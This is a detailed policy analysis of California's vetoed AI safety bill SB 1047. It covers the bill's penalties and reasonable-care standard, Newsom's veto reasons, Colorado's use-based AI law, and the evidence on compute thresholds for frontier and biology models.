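Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. The largest civil penalties applied if a violation caused death, bodily harm, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, a first penalty would have been at most about $10 million, a fiftieth of the $500 million minimum for a property loss to count as a critical harm.

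Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages, and the bill set no cap on them. Developers could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers. If a company had structured itself to unreasonably avoid liability, a court could make its affiliates pay too.

Supporters sometimes described these provisions as narrower than they were. thezvi's guide says in its short summary that the attorney general could fine a developer whose violation led to a critical harm. But the penalty clause did not mention critical harm, so a violation that caused one injury would have been enough for a fine. In his July letter to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. The final text let the attorney general seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) for any violation,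 even one that hurt nobody.

Anthropic had objected to enforcement before any harm occurred. In its July letter, the company said that safety testing was too new for the state to know which measures worked, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when first applying it to a product launch. It proposed that the state require companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but not decide what the protocol contained. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

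The August amendments moved some way towards this. They limited the large penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat, and the final list of remedies omitted deleting a model's weights, which the June draft had allowed. thezvi called it "rather scary" to impose serious fines only after a potentially catastrophic harm. Liability after the fact is also a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. The final bill addressed this problem mainly through injunctions.

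### The dispute over "reasonable"

Until August, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill explained only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The firm had also claimed that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for the listed harms. Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the bill's sentence about certainty contradicted this claim.

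The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. It means the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the circumstances. Lawyers often explain the idea with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. It prevents $5 million of expected loss, so a careful developer would adopt it. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would prevent $500,000, and leaving it out would be easier to defend.

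For a new kind of AI model, nobody could estimate P to within a factor of ten. Andreessen Horowitz similarly said that developers and auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use. Supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight*, a response to House Democrats who opposed the bill, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had published guidance in July 2024 on managing the risks of such models. Developers had to consider such guidance but did not have to follow it.

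The final text also gave courts four factors to weigh: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with competitors was probably the most useful in practice, because a court could apply it without estimating probabilities. But a whole industry can be careless, and the bill allowed for this by making the factors "relevant but not conclusive".

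Supporters also argued that the bill's reasonable care standard was not new. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and that software companies wrongly assume they are exempt. Wiener said that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer, whereas only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047.

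Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was limited in practice, because contracts between software companies and their users usually prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is a fair point about customers who lose money, but it has little bearing on someone who is injured by a cyberattack on a hospital and has no contract with the software company. The firm had a stronger argument that the bill created new obligations. Ordinary negligence law does not require a company to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor, and it rarely lets the state act before anyone has been harmed.

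Anthropic still had doubts about this part of the bill after the amendments. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. It worried that the attorney general could use injunctions too freely, and that auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" under rules that a state agency had yet to write. Developers would not have had to adopt an auditor's recommendations, but they would have had to publish the report, and the attorney general could have used a critical one as evidence in court.

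## Newsom's veto and the argument from deployment context

Lobbying over SB 1047 began well before the bill reached Newsom. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Roll Call (2024) also lists Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress as opponents.

Some of this pressure had little to do with which models the bill covered. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, and wrote that it supported the intent of some of the bill's provisions. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Anthropic mostly wanted changes to enforcement, and by 21 August it placed the amended bill halfway between the original and its own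 proposal.

The members of Congress did object to the bill's targets. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained to Wiener on 7 August that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation and discrimination. On 15 August she and seven colleagues urged Newsom to veto it, a rare move according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Four days later Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They wanted lawmakers to target misuse that was already happening, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. They also objected to the size test because it would cover only a few large firms, which could bend the rules in their own favour.

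Other critics wanted the law to regulate how AI is used rather than how models are built. A joint letter published on the website of NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, said the bill's fundamental problem was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". Academic critics summed up this view as "safety is not a model property", a phrase the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had coined earlier that year. For example, a model might write an email that persuades office staff to reset their passwords. A company could use the email to train its employees, and a thief could use the same email to rob them. The model has no information about who will send it. On this view, the law should put the burden on people who can see the context.

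Supporters answered that some dangers arise as soon as a company builds a system. Former OpenAI employees warned in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that companies racing towards more general AI could create systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks along the way.

### The veto message

In his message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) made three objections to the way the bill chose its targets:

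- Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".
- The bill did not consider whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It therefore imposed stringent standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
- The bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where the abilities of AI systems were heading.

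Newsom rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. Lofgren welcomed the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, but that was not Newsom's reason for the veto.

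### Small models

Newsom was right that the bill left a gap. SB 1047 had no lower threshold for biological models, while Biden's executive order set one at 10^23 operations. A protein-design model trained with 10^24 operations would have exceeded the federal threshold, but at $2 per chip-hour its computation would have cost about $1.4 million, roughly a seventieth of SB 1047's cost threshold.

Small models can also gain abilities from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs. thezvi quotes the researcher Ashwinee Panda, who found Newsom's focus on size prescient because distillation would bring dangerous abilities to small models. A distilled model is a new model, so it would probably not have counted as a derivative under SB 1047 either. How much small models could do was an empirical question, which Newsom's own working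 group took up the following year.

However, this objection supports a better capability trigger. California could have added a lower threshold for biological models, let a state agency designate individual models as the European Commission can, or restored the performance test that Wiener had dropped in June. Each of these would have extended the duties to smaller developers, and Newsom's veto message, taken literally, called for regulating some of them. Yet many opponents of the bill said they wanted to protect smaller developers. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked Newsom after the veto for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia".

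The claim about false security also assumes that people would relax because the law existed. Newsom had signed over a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous 30 days, and each left most of the field unregulated. Wiener (2024) had answered a similar complaint from Lofgren in August, explaining in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that California's legislature usually considers bills one at a time and rarely expects one to solve a whole problem. He listed nine other bills, on subjects from election deepfakes to automated decisions.

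The worry about false security is more convincing if legislators would have considered catastrophic risk dealt with once they had passed SB 1047. The law could not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train until they legislated again.

### Harmless uses of large models

Accepting Newsom's objection about deployment would have narrowed the law. A company might use one of the largest models to answer questions about a shop's opening hours, while a hospital used a much smaller one to sort medical records. Under SB 1047, only the large model's developer would have had duties. A rule based on use would instead cover the hospital's model, and would be better for most everyday harms.

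But the bill required the developer to test and safeguard the model itself, rather than regulating functions in the way Newsom's phrase suggests. These duties did not increase as customers found new uses for the model. The shop that put a covered model on its website would have had no duties under the bill. thezvi made this point in a line-by-line reply to the veto, adding that use-based rules are the kind that burden basic functions, since someone must check each function against them.

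People who used a model harmlessly could still have paid for compliance indirectly. If compliance cost a developer $20 million a year, that would be 20 cents each for 100 million users, but $400,000 each for the 50 corporate customers of a weather-forecasting model. Newsom's objection applies best to cases like the weather model, where a very expensive, specialised model has few users and no dangerous abilities. Such cases were hypothetical in 2024, and a legislature could have handled them by exempting models from the yearly audit once they had passed their tests.

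Share prices showed little sign that investors expected the bill to be costly. thezvi notes that the big AI companies' shares barely moved on 17 September, when traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the bill's chances from 46% to 20%. They also moved little on the first trading day after the veto. This is weak evidence, because a cost that would hurt a startup might not affect the share price of Google or Nvidia, and other news affected chip companies that week. Still, it counts against the larger claims about damage to the industry.

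Newsom described the key question as whether to regulate by cost and computation or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 did both in sequence, as Wiener had pointed out to Lofgren. It used cost and computation to decide which developers had to assess their models for danger, and most of their further duties depended on what they found. The assessment also took some account of context, because how a developer released a model affected the risk.

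A state that ignored size altogether would need another way to decide whose systems to evaluate, since it could hardly evaluate all of them. The governor's supporters could fairly reply that part of the bill's burden, such as the yearly audit, did not depend on evaluation results.

Newsom was willing to accept a broad trigger when the duty was light. That month he also signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data before making a system available to Californians. It has a few exceptions, such as systems for flying aircraft, but it applies regardless of the developer's size or whether the use is risky. His complaint about basic functions would apply to AB 2013 too, unless he was really objecting to how much SB 1047 demanded.

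### What a use trigger looks like in Colorado

Four months before the veto, Colorado had passed a law of the kind Newsom seemed to want. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called SB 205, applied its main duties to "high-risk" AI systems and did not mention computing power. A system was high-risk if, when deployed, it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

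Suppose a property company with 60 employees uses software to score rental applicants. Under SB 205 it would have had to adopt a risk management policy, assess the system's impact every year and tell applicants about the software before deciding. Rejected applicants could have asked the company to correct wrong data and could have appealed the decision, with a human reviewing the appeal if technically feasible. None of these requirements would have applied if the company had used the same model only to write its newsletter.

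SB 205 addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. The law suits that harm well. The scoring tool causes discrimination only when a landlord uses it to choose tenants. The landlord knows about that use, and the rejected applicant is an identifiable person to whom the law can give rights.

Regulation based on deployment context is much harder to apply to a model with no fixed use. SB 205 left out chatbots that give information and answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they played a substantial part in a consequential decision. The law that replaced it, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using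 it for them. An employer that ignored the policy and used the chatbot to choose staff would probably still be covered, but the chatbot's developer would owe the employer almost nothing, however capable the model was.

Deliberate misuse is even harder for such a law to reach. SB 205 required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of their systems. An attack on a power grid is not an intended and contracted use, and it doesn't involve the kind of decision the law covers, such as whether someone gets a loan. A legislature could add "building weapons" to a list of forbidden uses, but that would largely repeat the criminal law, and people building weapons would not file impact assessments. thezvi argues that once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no control over what foreign governments or criminals do with them.

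For biological and chemical weapons, Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal rules to control the physical tools an attacker would need, as an alternative to regulating models or their uses. Such rules are a good idea whether or not a law also regulates models, because they would stop some attackers who don't use AI. They would not prevent cyberattacks, which need no special materials. The proposal also assumes that the physical controls work. Wiener's letter quotes Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to help create novel pathogens and said that "today we cannot defend against those things".

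A law that regulates how a model is used does not reach a model that nobody has deployed. SB 205 exempted research and testing before a system went on the market, unless the tests took place under real-world conditions. The 2026 law excludes systems that a developer uses only for research or internal purposes, provided they play no part in consequential decisions about people. These exemptions are sensible for discrimination, because an unreleased hiring tool has not rejected anyone. They would leave a serious gap in a law about catastrophes, because unreleased models can also cause harm, a possibility that the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 brought to lawmakers' attention.

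The table compares how three triggers apply to five hypothetical systems. Its very large models meet both of SB 1047's size tests and have dangerous abilities.

| System | SB 1047 | A capability test for models of any size | Colorado's SB 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that an employer uses to rank job applicants | No | No | Yes |
| Small model that can design toxins, free to download | No | Yes | No |
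| Very large model that an employer uses to rank job applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Very large model that answers questions about a shop's opening hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Very large model still in its developer's own tests | Yes | Yes | No |

Newsom's worry about small models is a reason to cover a small model that designs toxins. Regulating by deployment context would leave that model out, along with a very large model used in a shop and one still in testing. His objections about small models and deployment context could both be right about different harms, but no single change to SB 1047's trigger would have met both.

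Other use triggers would address severe harms better than SB 205 does. A law could set duties for anyone who lets an AI system control a dam or a power grid. That law would apply if a small model ran the grid badly, while SB 1047 would not. Critical infrastructure, which Newsom's message twice described as under threat, is probably the strongest argument for putting use triggers into a law on catastrophic risk. Such a law would cover accidents where someone has openly put an AI system in charge, but not attacks by someone using a model from outside.

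### The cost of regulating uses

Use triggers also require lawmakers to decide which uses a law covers, and Colorado has struggled to do so. The state postponed its AI law, SB 205, from February to June 2026. In April the AI company xAI challenged it on constitutional grounds, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement (McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the order). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes it as a set of rules on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. SB 205's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that the original had been "pretty aggressive".

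The replacement applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. If software ranks 200 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the ranking clearly counts. If the software only summarises each application for the manager, the law exempts it, as long as it makes no inference that materially influences the outcome. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could decide the case as surely as a low score, and it is hard to say whether the exemption covers it.

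Businesses were still disputing that line in late October 2026, about two months before the law was due to take effect. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the state's draft rules presumed material influence too readily and went beyond the statute. The Chamber also wanted at least a year to comply after the final rules appeared. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but a company covered by Colorado's law has to examine how its staff make each kind of decision.

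A use trigger can also apply to every sizeable landlord, lender and employer in a state, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of developers. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, pointed to a smaller example in California, where an executive order from Newsom required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. thezvi warned opponents of SB 1047 that they would miss the bill once lawmakers turned to regulating uses. That prediction has partly come true. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules on automated decisions, written under its privacy law, take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's. They apply only to businesses that the privacy law covers.

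Rules triggered by how a model is used are still needed. Someone denied a home because of a faulty score needs a remedy, and no rule about training compute will provide one. But these rules are not a less burdensome way to do what SB 1047 was meant to do.

### The missing analysis

Newsom's complaint about evidence is the hardest to assess, because he did not say what an "empirical trajectory analysis" would contain. Presumably it would estimate what models could do at each level of compute, how quickly that was changing, and when particular abilities would become dangerous.

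Wiener had some evidence of this kind, mostly expert opinion. In his letter to Lofgren, he cited a specialist who had tested one model intensively and thought that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" at biology within a year. He also cited OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. Neither he nor anyone else had measurements showing that danger began near 10^26 operations, a number Biden's order had used as a placeholder.

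Lofgren and Eshoo went further and argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". They cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, to show how unsettled the science was, and claimed that it had debunked reports of new abilities emerging in large models. The paper argues that apparently sudden jumps in ability often come from how researchers score the tests, and that smoother measures show gradual, predictable improvement. If that is right, it helps the case for a compute threshold, because a regulator can plan much more easily for abilities that rise steadily with compute than for abilities that appear without warning.

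A better analysis might have shown that 10^26 was the wrong number or that another measure of capability was preferable, but it would not have shown that the law should regulate uses. This objection therefore does not support the one about deployment context. The bill also allowed for such analysis, since it would have required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year based on the scientific literature.

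Much of the evidence would have had to come from the developers, who run most of the tests on the strongest models. SB 1047 would have required them to record those tests and publish redacted audit reports. Newsom could reply that a state should study a problem before it imposes penalties, and that a lighter law could have obtained the same information. This seems to me a reasonable argument for a different bill, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement that safety protocols "must be adopted", since the bill's main requirement was that developers write and follow a safety protocol.

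### Whether Newsom meant it

Many supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's stated reasons. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, doubted that anyone in California thought he had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. Weeks earlier, Newsom had warned of its "chilling effect", a complaint about too much regulation. thezvi attributed the veto to lobbying, concern for the industry, or Newsom's presidential ambitions. Jack Clark of Anthropic took Newsom at his word and welcomed his agreement that the industry needed rules.

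Newsom's motives do not affect whether his arguments were sound, but they mattered for what California would do next. He announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and startup founder, would help lead the work on new guardrails with Tino Cuéllar, who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Li had vocally opposed SB 1047, as Fortune (2024) reported, and had written that it would harm American innovation. thezvi took her appointment as a sign that the state would regulate uses and leave the largest models alone.

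## The California Report and the evidence on compute thresholds

Newsom's working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and issued its final version, the California Report, that June. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the writing. The California Report does not endorse or oppose any bill. But Newsom's veto message had criticized SB 1047 for selecting models by size, so the group had to work out what other criteria a law could use.

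The California Report's chapter on thresholds compares ways to set them but does not estimate what models can do at each level of compute, so it supplies only part of the "empirical trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing. The chapter also describes SB 1047's test as the $100 million cost alone, although the bill required more than 10^26 operations too.

### Four kinds of threshold

The quantities that a threshold in an AI law could use fall into four kinds, each with precedents in other areas of regulation.

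| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere | Main fault for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with at most 10 employees may skip some workplace injury records | Misses small firms with powerful models and catches large firms that are only trying AI out |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | US clean-air permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Ignores how people distribute and use the model, and goes out of date |
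| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | Experts do not agree on which tests to trust |
| Its impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | Developers may not know, especially if they publish the weights |

Bommasani and colleagues would choose the trigger according to the law's purpose. To protect startups, a legislature can exempt firms with few employees or little revenue. To stop people misusing a dangerous ability, it should rely on tests of that ability, and if it fears large-scale disruption, it should consider how widely people use a model. By this reasoning, SB 1047, a bill about weapons and cyberattacks, should have used test results.

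Practical considerations favor compute. The group names three: when a developer can know a metric's value, how hard the metric is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two, as Heim and Koessler had argued.

Compute thresholds have a mixed record on outside checking, because the public cannot verify how much compute went into training a model, whereas anyone with access to the model can rerun a test on it. Outside checking matters because companies have reason to decide that a law doesn't cover them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York rule on AI that left that decision to the companies, and little visible compliance followed.

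The group advises against the usual measures of company size, because DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company, had just built a very influential model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also had few employees by the standards of large businesses. SB 53 later added a revenue test anyway, alongside its compute threshold. Spending on a model is also hard to compare between developers, but some legislators prefer it as a measure. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any one model.

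Bommasani and colleagues find training compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but they list many faults. Models that produce text, images or video use very different amounts of it. Better training methods make any fixed threshold obsolete, and training compute doesn't show how people will use the model. Two newer trends add to these problems. Developers are shifting computation from training to the time of use, and they increasingly train models on the output of other models, which makes training compute harder to count. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold, if a law uses one at all, may work best as an easily applied first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler had given the same advice a year earlier.

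### Who should move the line

The group also wanted a way to change thresholds, including replacing the measure itself. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) gave their most detailed advice on this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments on the group's draft that the Institute for Law & AI published as the authors' own views. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and expect any fixed definition to fail by default, by covering too much, too little or both.

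Arnold and Bernardo warn that legislators tend to omit provisions for updating thresholds. They cite SB 1047, saying its final draft adjusted only for inflation. That is true of the dollar figures, but the Government Operations Agency would have had to update the compute thresholds every year.

Bommasani and colleagues see three obstacles to updating thresholds. Companies dislike surprises, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law, and state agencies may lack the expertise. They propose that the legislature write a clause limiting what future updates may cover, for instance only the most advanced models in at least one domain, or models that substantially raise the risk of a named harm. An agency with access to experts would then adjust the thresholds within those limits, on a fixed timetable and after public comment. They do not say which California agency should do it. SB 53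 is more cautious and has the California Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, weighing much the same three practical considerations that Bommasani and colleagues had listed.

The wording of such a clause would matter because "most advanced in at least one domain" could cover a small model that leads the world in designing proteins, while a clause limited to the most advanced general-purpose models would always exclude it.

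Arnold and Bernardo also point out that changing the threshold is often a clumsy way to spare developers a burden. A law can instead exempt a class of developers, give them fewer duties, or release a model from some duties if it has been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk. The last option would suit the weather model that takes a lot of compute to train but is harmless. They recommend pairing compute with capability tests, using compute to identify which models to test and the test results, which are a better measure, to determine which duties apply.

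### Which models exceed 10^26

The first model known to have passed 10^26 operations was Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI's forecast *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A separate Epoch AI list, updated until about the middle of that year, has 33 models from twelve organisations above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Only two of them have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported in October that outside analysts still put only a few models above 10^26.

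In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues named eight examples of frontier models, one each from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Epoch AI's estimates put only xAI's Grok-3 above the 10^26 threshold, though it had no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that its model on the list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a message reproduced by Willison (2025). Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 3.4 × 10^25. By its estimates, Grok-3 took more than thirteen times as much computation as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the governor's experts placed in the same class.

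That supports Newsom's view of size, but the compute estimates behind it are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. Those estimates cannot be evidence that compute predicts test scores, because the method assumes it does. For models whose true compute is known, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 operations, could easily be above or below the 10^26 threshold.

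DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 operations to train but scored like a model that had taken 4.6 × 10^24. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released within months of DeepSeek-V2, scored like a model trained with about a third less compute than it actually used. Competent developers working in the same year can thus differ severalfold in how efficiently they use compute. A compute threshold can therefore separate models that differ a hundredfold, but it is of little use for telling apart models within a factor of five of each other.

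The number of covered models will grow. Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios give 10 and 80 for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030. The forecast excludes unannounced models and counts a base model and all later versions built on it as one model.

Most of the early models above a compute threshold will probably come from a few companies. Epoch AI identified five American labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which had taken over Grok. The largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

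### How quickly the line drifts

Training methods improve, so a developer needs less compute each year to reach a given ability. OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that matching the image-recognition score of AlexNet, a 2012 model, took 44 times less compute by 2019. That means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Language models seem to have improved faster. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

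The price of using a model with a fixed level of performance has fallen faster still, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. These figures cannot be used directly in a calculation about training thresholds, because they cover running a model rather than training one and reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better methods.

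Take the slower rate first. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the compute that matches 10^26 operations of 2024 training after t months is

C = 10^26 × 2^(−t/16).

The 30 months from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2026 give a gain of 2^1.875, or about 3.7 times, so a developer using up-to-date methods at the end of 2026 would need about 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

| Efficiency doubles every | Gain by end of 2026 | Compute equal to 10^26 in mid-2024 | When 10^25 is enough |
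|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 13.5 times | 7.4 × 10^24 | September 2026 |
| 16 months | 3.7 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | December 2028 |
| 24 months | 2.4 times | 4.2 × 10^25 | February 2031 |

The calculation assumes a steady rate of improvement, a developer that knows the latest methods, and gains that apply equally to dangerous abilities and to the ones researchers usually measure. The last assumption is the weakest, because scores on benchmarks of general ability may improve faster or slower than skill at tasks such as breaking into computer networks. The result also depends on the starting date, and counting from the end of 2024 instead gives 3.5 × 10^25 at the 16-month rate.

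Many developers can afford training runs of this size. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had estimated the training compute of ten models from six companies at between 2.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If one of those companies had repeated its run at the end of 2026 with the newest methods, the new model should have matched or outperformed a 10^26 model from 2024, but the state laws would not have counted it as a frontier model.

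Reaching a given ability takes less compute over time, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, and Epoch AI says that regulators will have to do so or cope with hundreds of models. The right choice depends on what the law is for. If a given ability is dangerous in itself, it stays dangerous when better models exist, so the threshold should fall as the ability takes less compute to reach. If the danger comes mainly from abilities that nobody has yet learned to defend against, the threshold should rise as the leading models use more compute.

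A compute threshold can follow only one of these two aims at a time. SB 1047's discarded performance test would have followed the first.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Developers once used nearly all of a model's compute for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. They now also use a good deal for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights towards whatever worked. A law can count this additional compute towards its threshold, as SB 53 does for both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

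Computation at the time of use, which engineers call inference, is harder to count. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before answering, and a user can also run many copies of it at once. Suppose a model finds a way into a certain network on 2% of its attempts. One attempt will probably fail. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%,

if the attempts are independent. The attacker needs to recognise success, which is easy when success means getting in. The model's training compute is the same in both cases.

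A model that is harmless on a small computing budget can be dangerous on a large one, and the user sets the budget. In *AI #172*, thezvi endorses a proposal that companies' safety policies should count inference compute when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and should test the model at several budgets. thezvi adds that a developer who later sells a mode that uses far more computation than it tested should repeat the safety evaluation. The capacity for such use is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6 times.

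Extra inference only partly weakens the case for a training compute threshold. Arnold and Bernardo point out that for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training compute still tends to do better. Extra inference therefore helps large models as well as small ones, and the strongest system at any moment is still likely to be a large model with a large inference budget. But inference can make a model just under the threshold more capable. Nobody can say in advance that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is safe if a rich user can make up much of the difference with inference.

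Distillation also narrows the gap, because the small model inherits abilities that someone else developed in a larger model, whose compute isn't counted in the small model's total. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that the treatment of derivative and distilled models should depend on the duty a rule imposes. A developer shouldn't have to file the same paperwork for ten similar models, but a rule meant to prevent a particular misuse has to cover distilled copies too, or users will switch to them.

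### How far open-weight models trail

Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so how soon open models match the abilities of closed ones matters more than the gap in their compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the strongest open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

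The figure shows that a law can do only so much by restraining the leading developers. If the best closed models of spring 2026 could do real damage to computer networks, then by October people could download a model about as good, and no Californian safety protocol governed how they used it. The figure doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was small, though. Z.ai may have spent a great deal on it, and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would count as a frontier model wherever its maker is based.

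According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. The law's drafters therefore did not assume that only models above the 10^26 threshold could be dangerous, which answers part of Newsom's worry about false security.

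### Biology models and the 10^23 line

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than text. They can predict what a mutation will do or propose new proteins, and biologists use them to look for drugs. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for these models, which California, New York and Illinois did not copy.

Training a general model with 10^23 operations is now ordinary. Epoch AI counted two models of any kind above that level in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. Biology models are smaller, but the leading ones have passed it. The startup EvolutionaryScale reported about 10^24 operations for ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used about twice that for Evo 2, a DNA model it released with open weights in 2025. The federal threshold would have covered both. Both are far below 10^26,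 and a 2025 Epoch AI search found no biology models above even 10^25.

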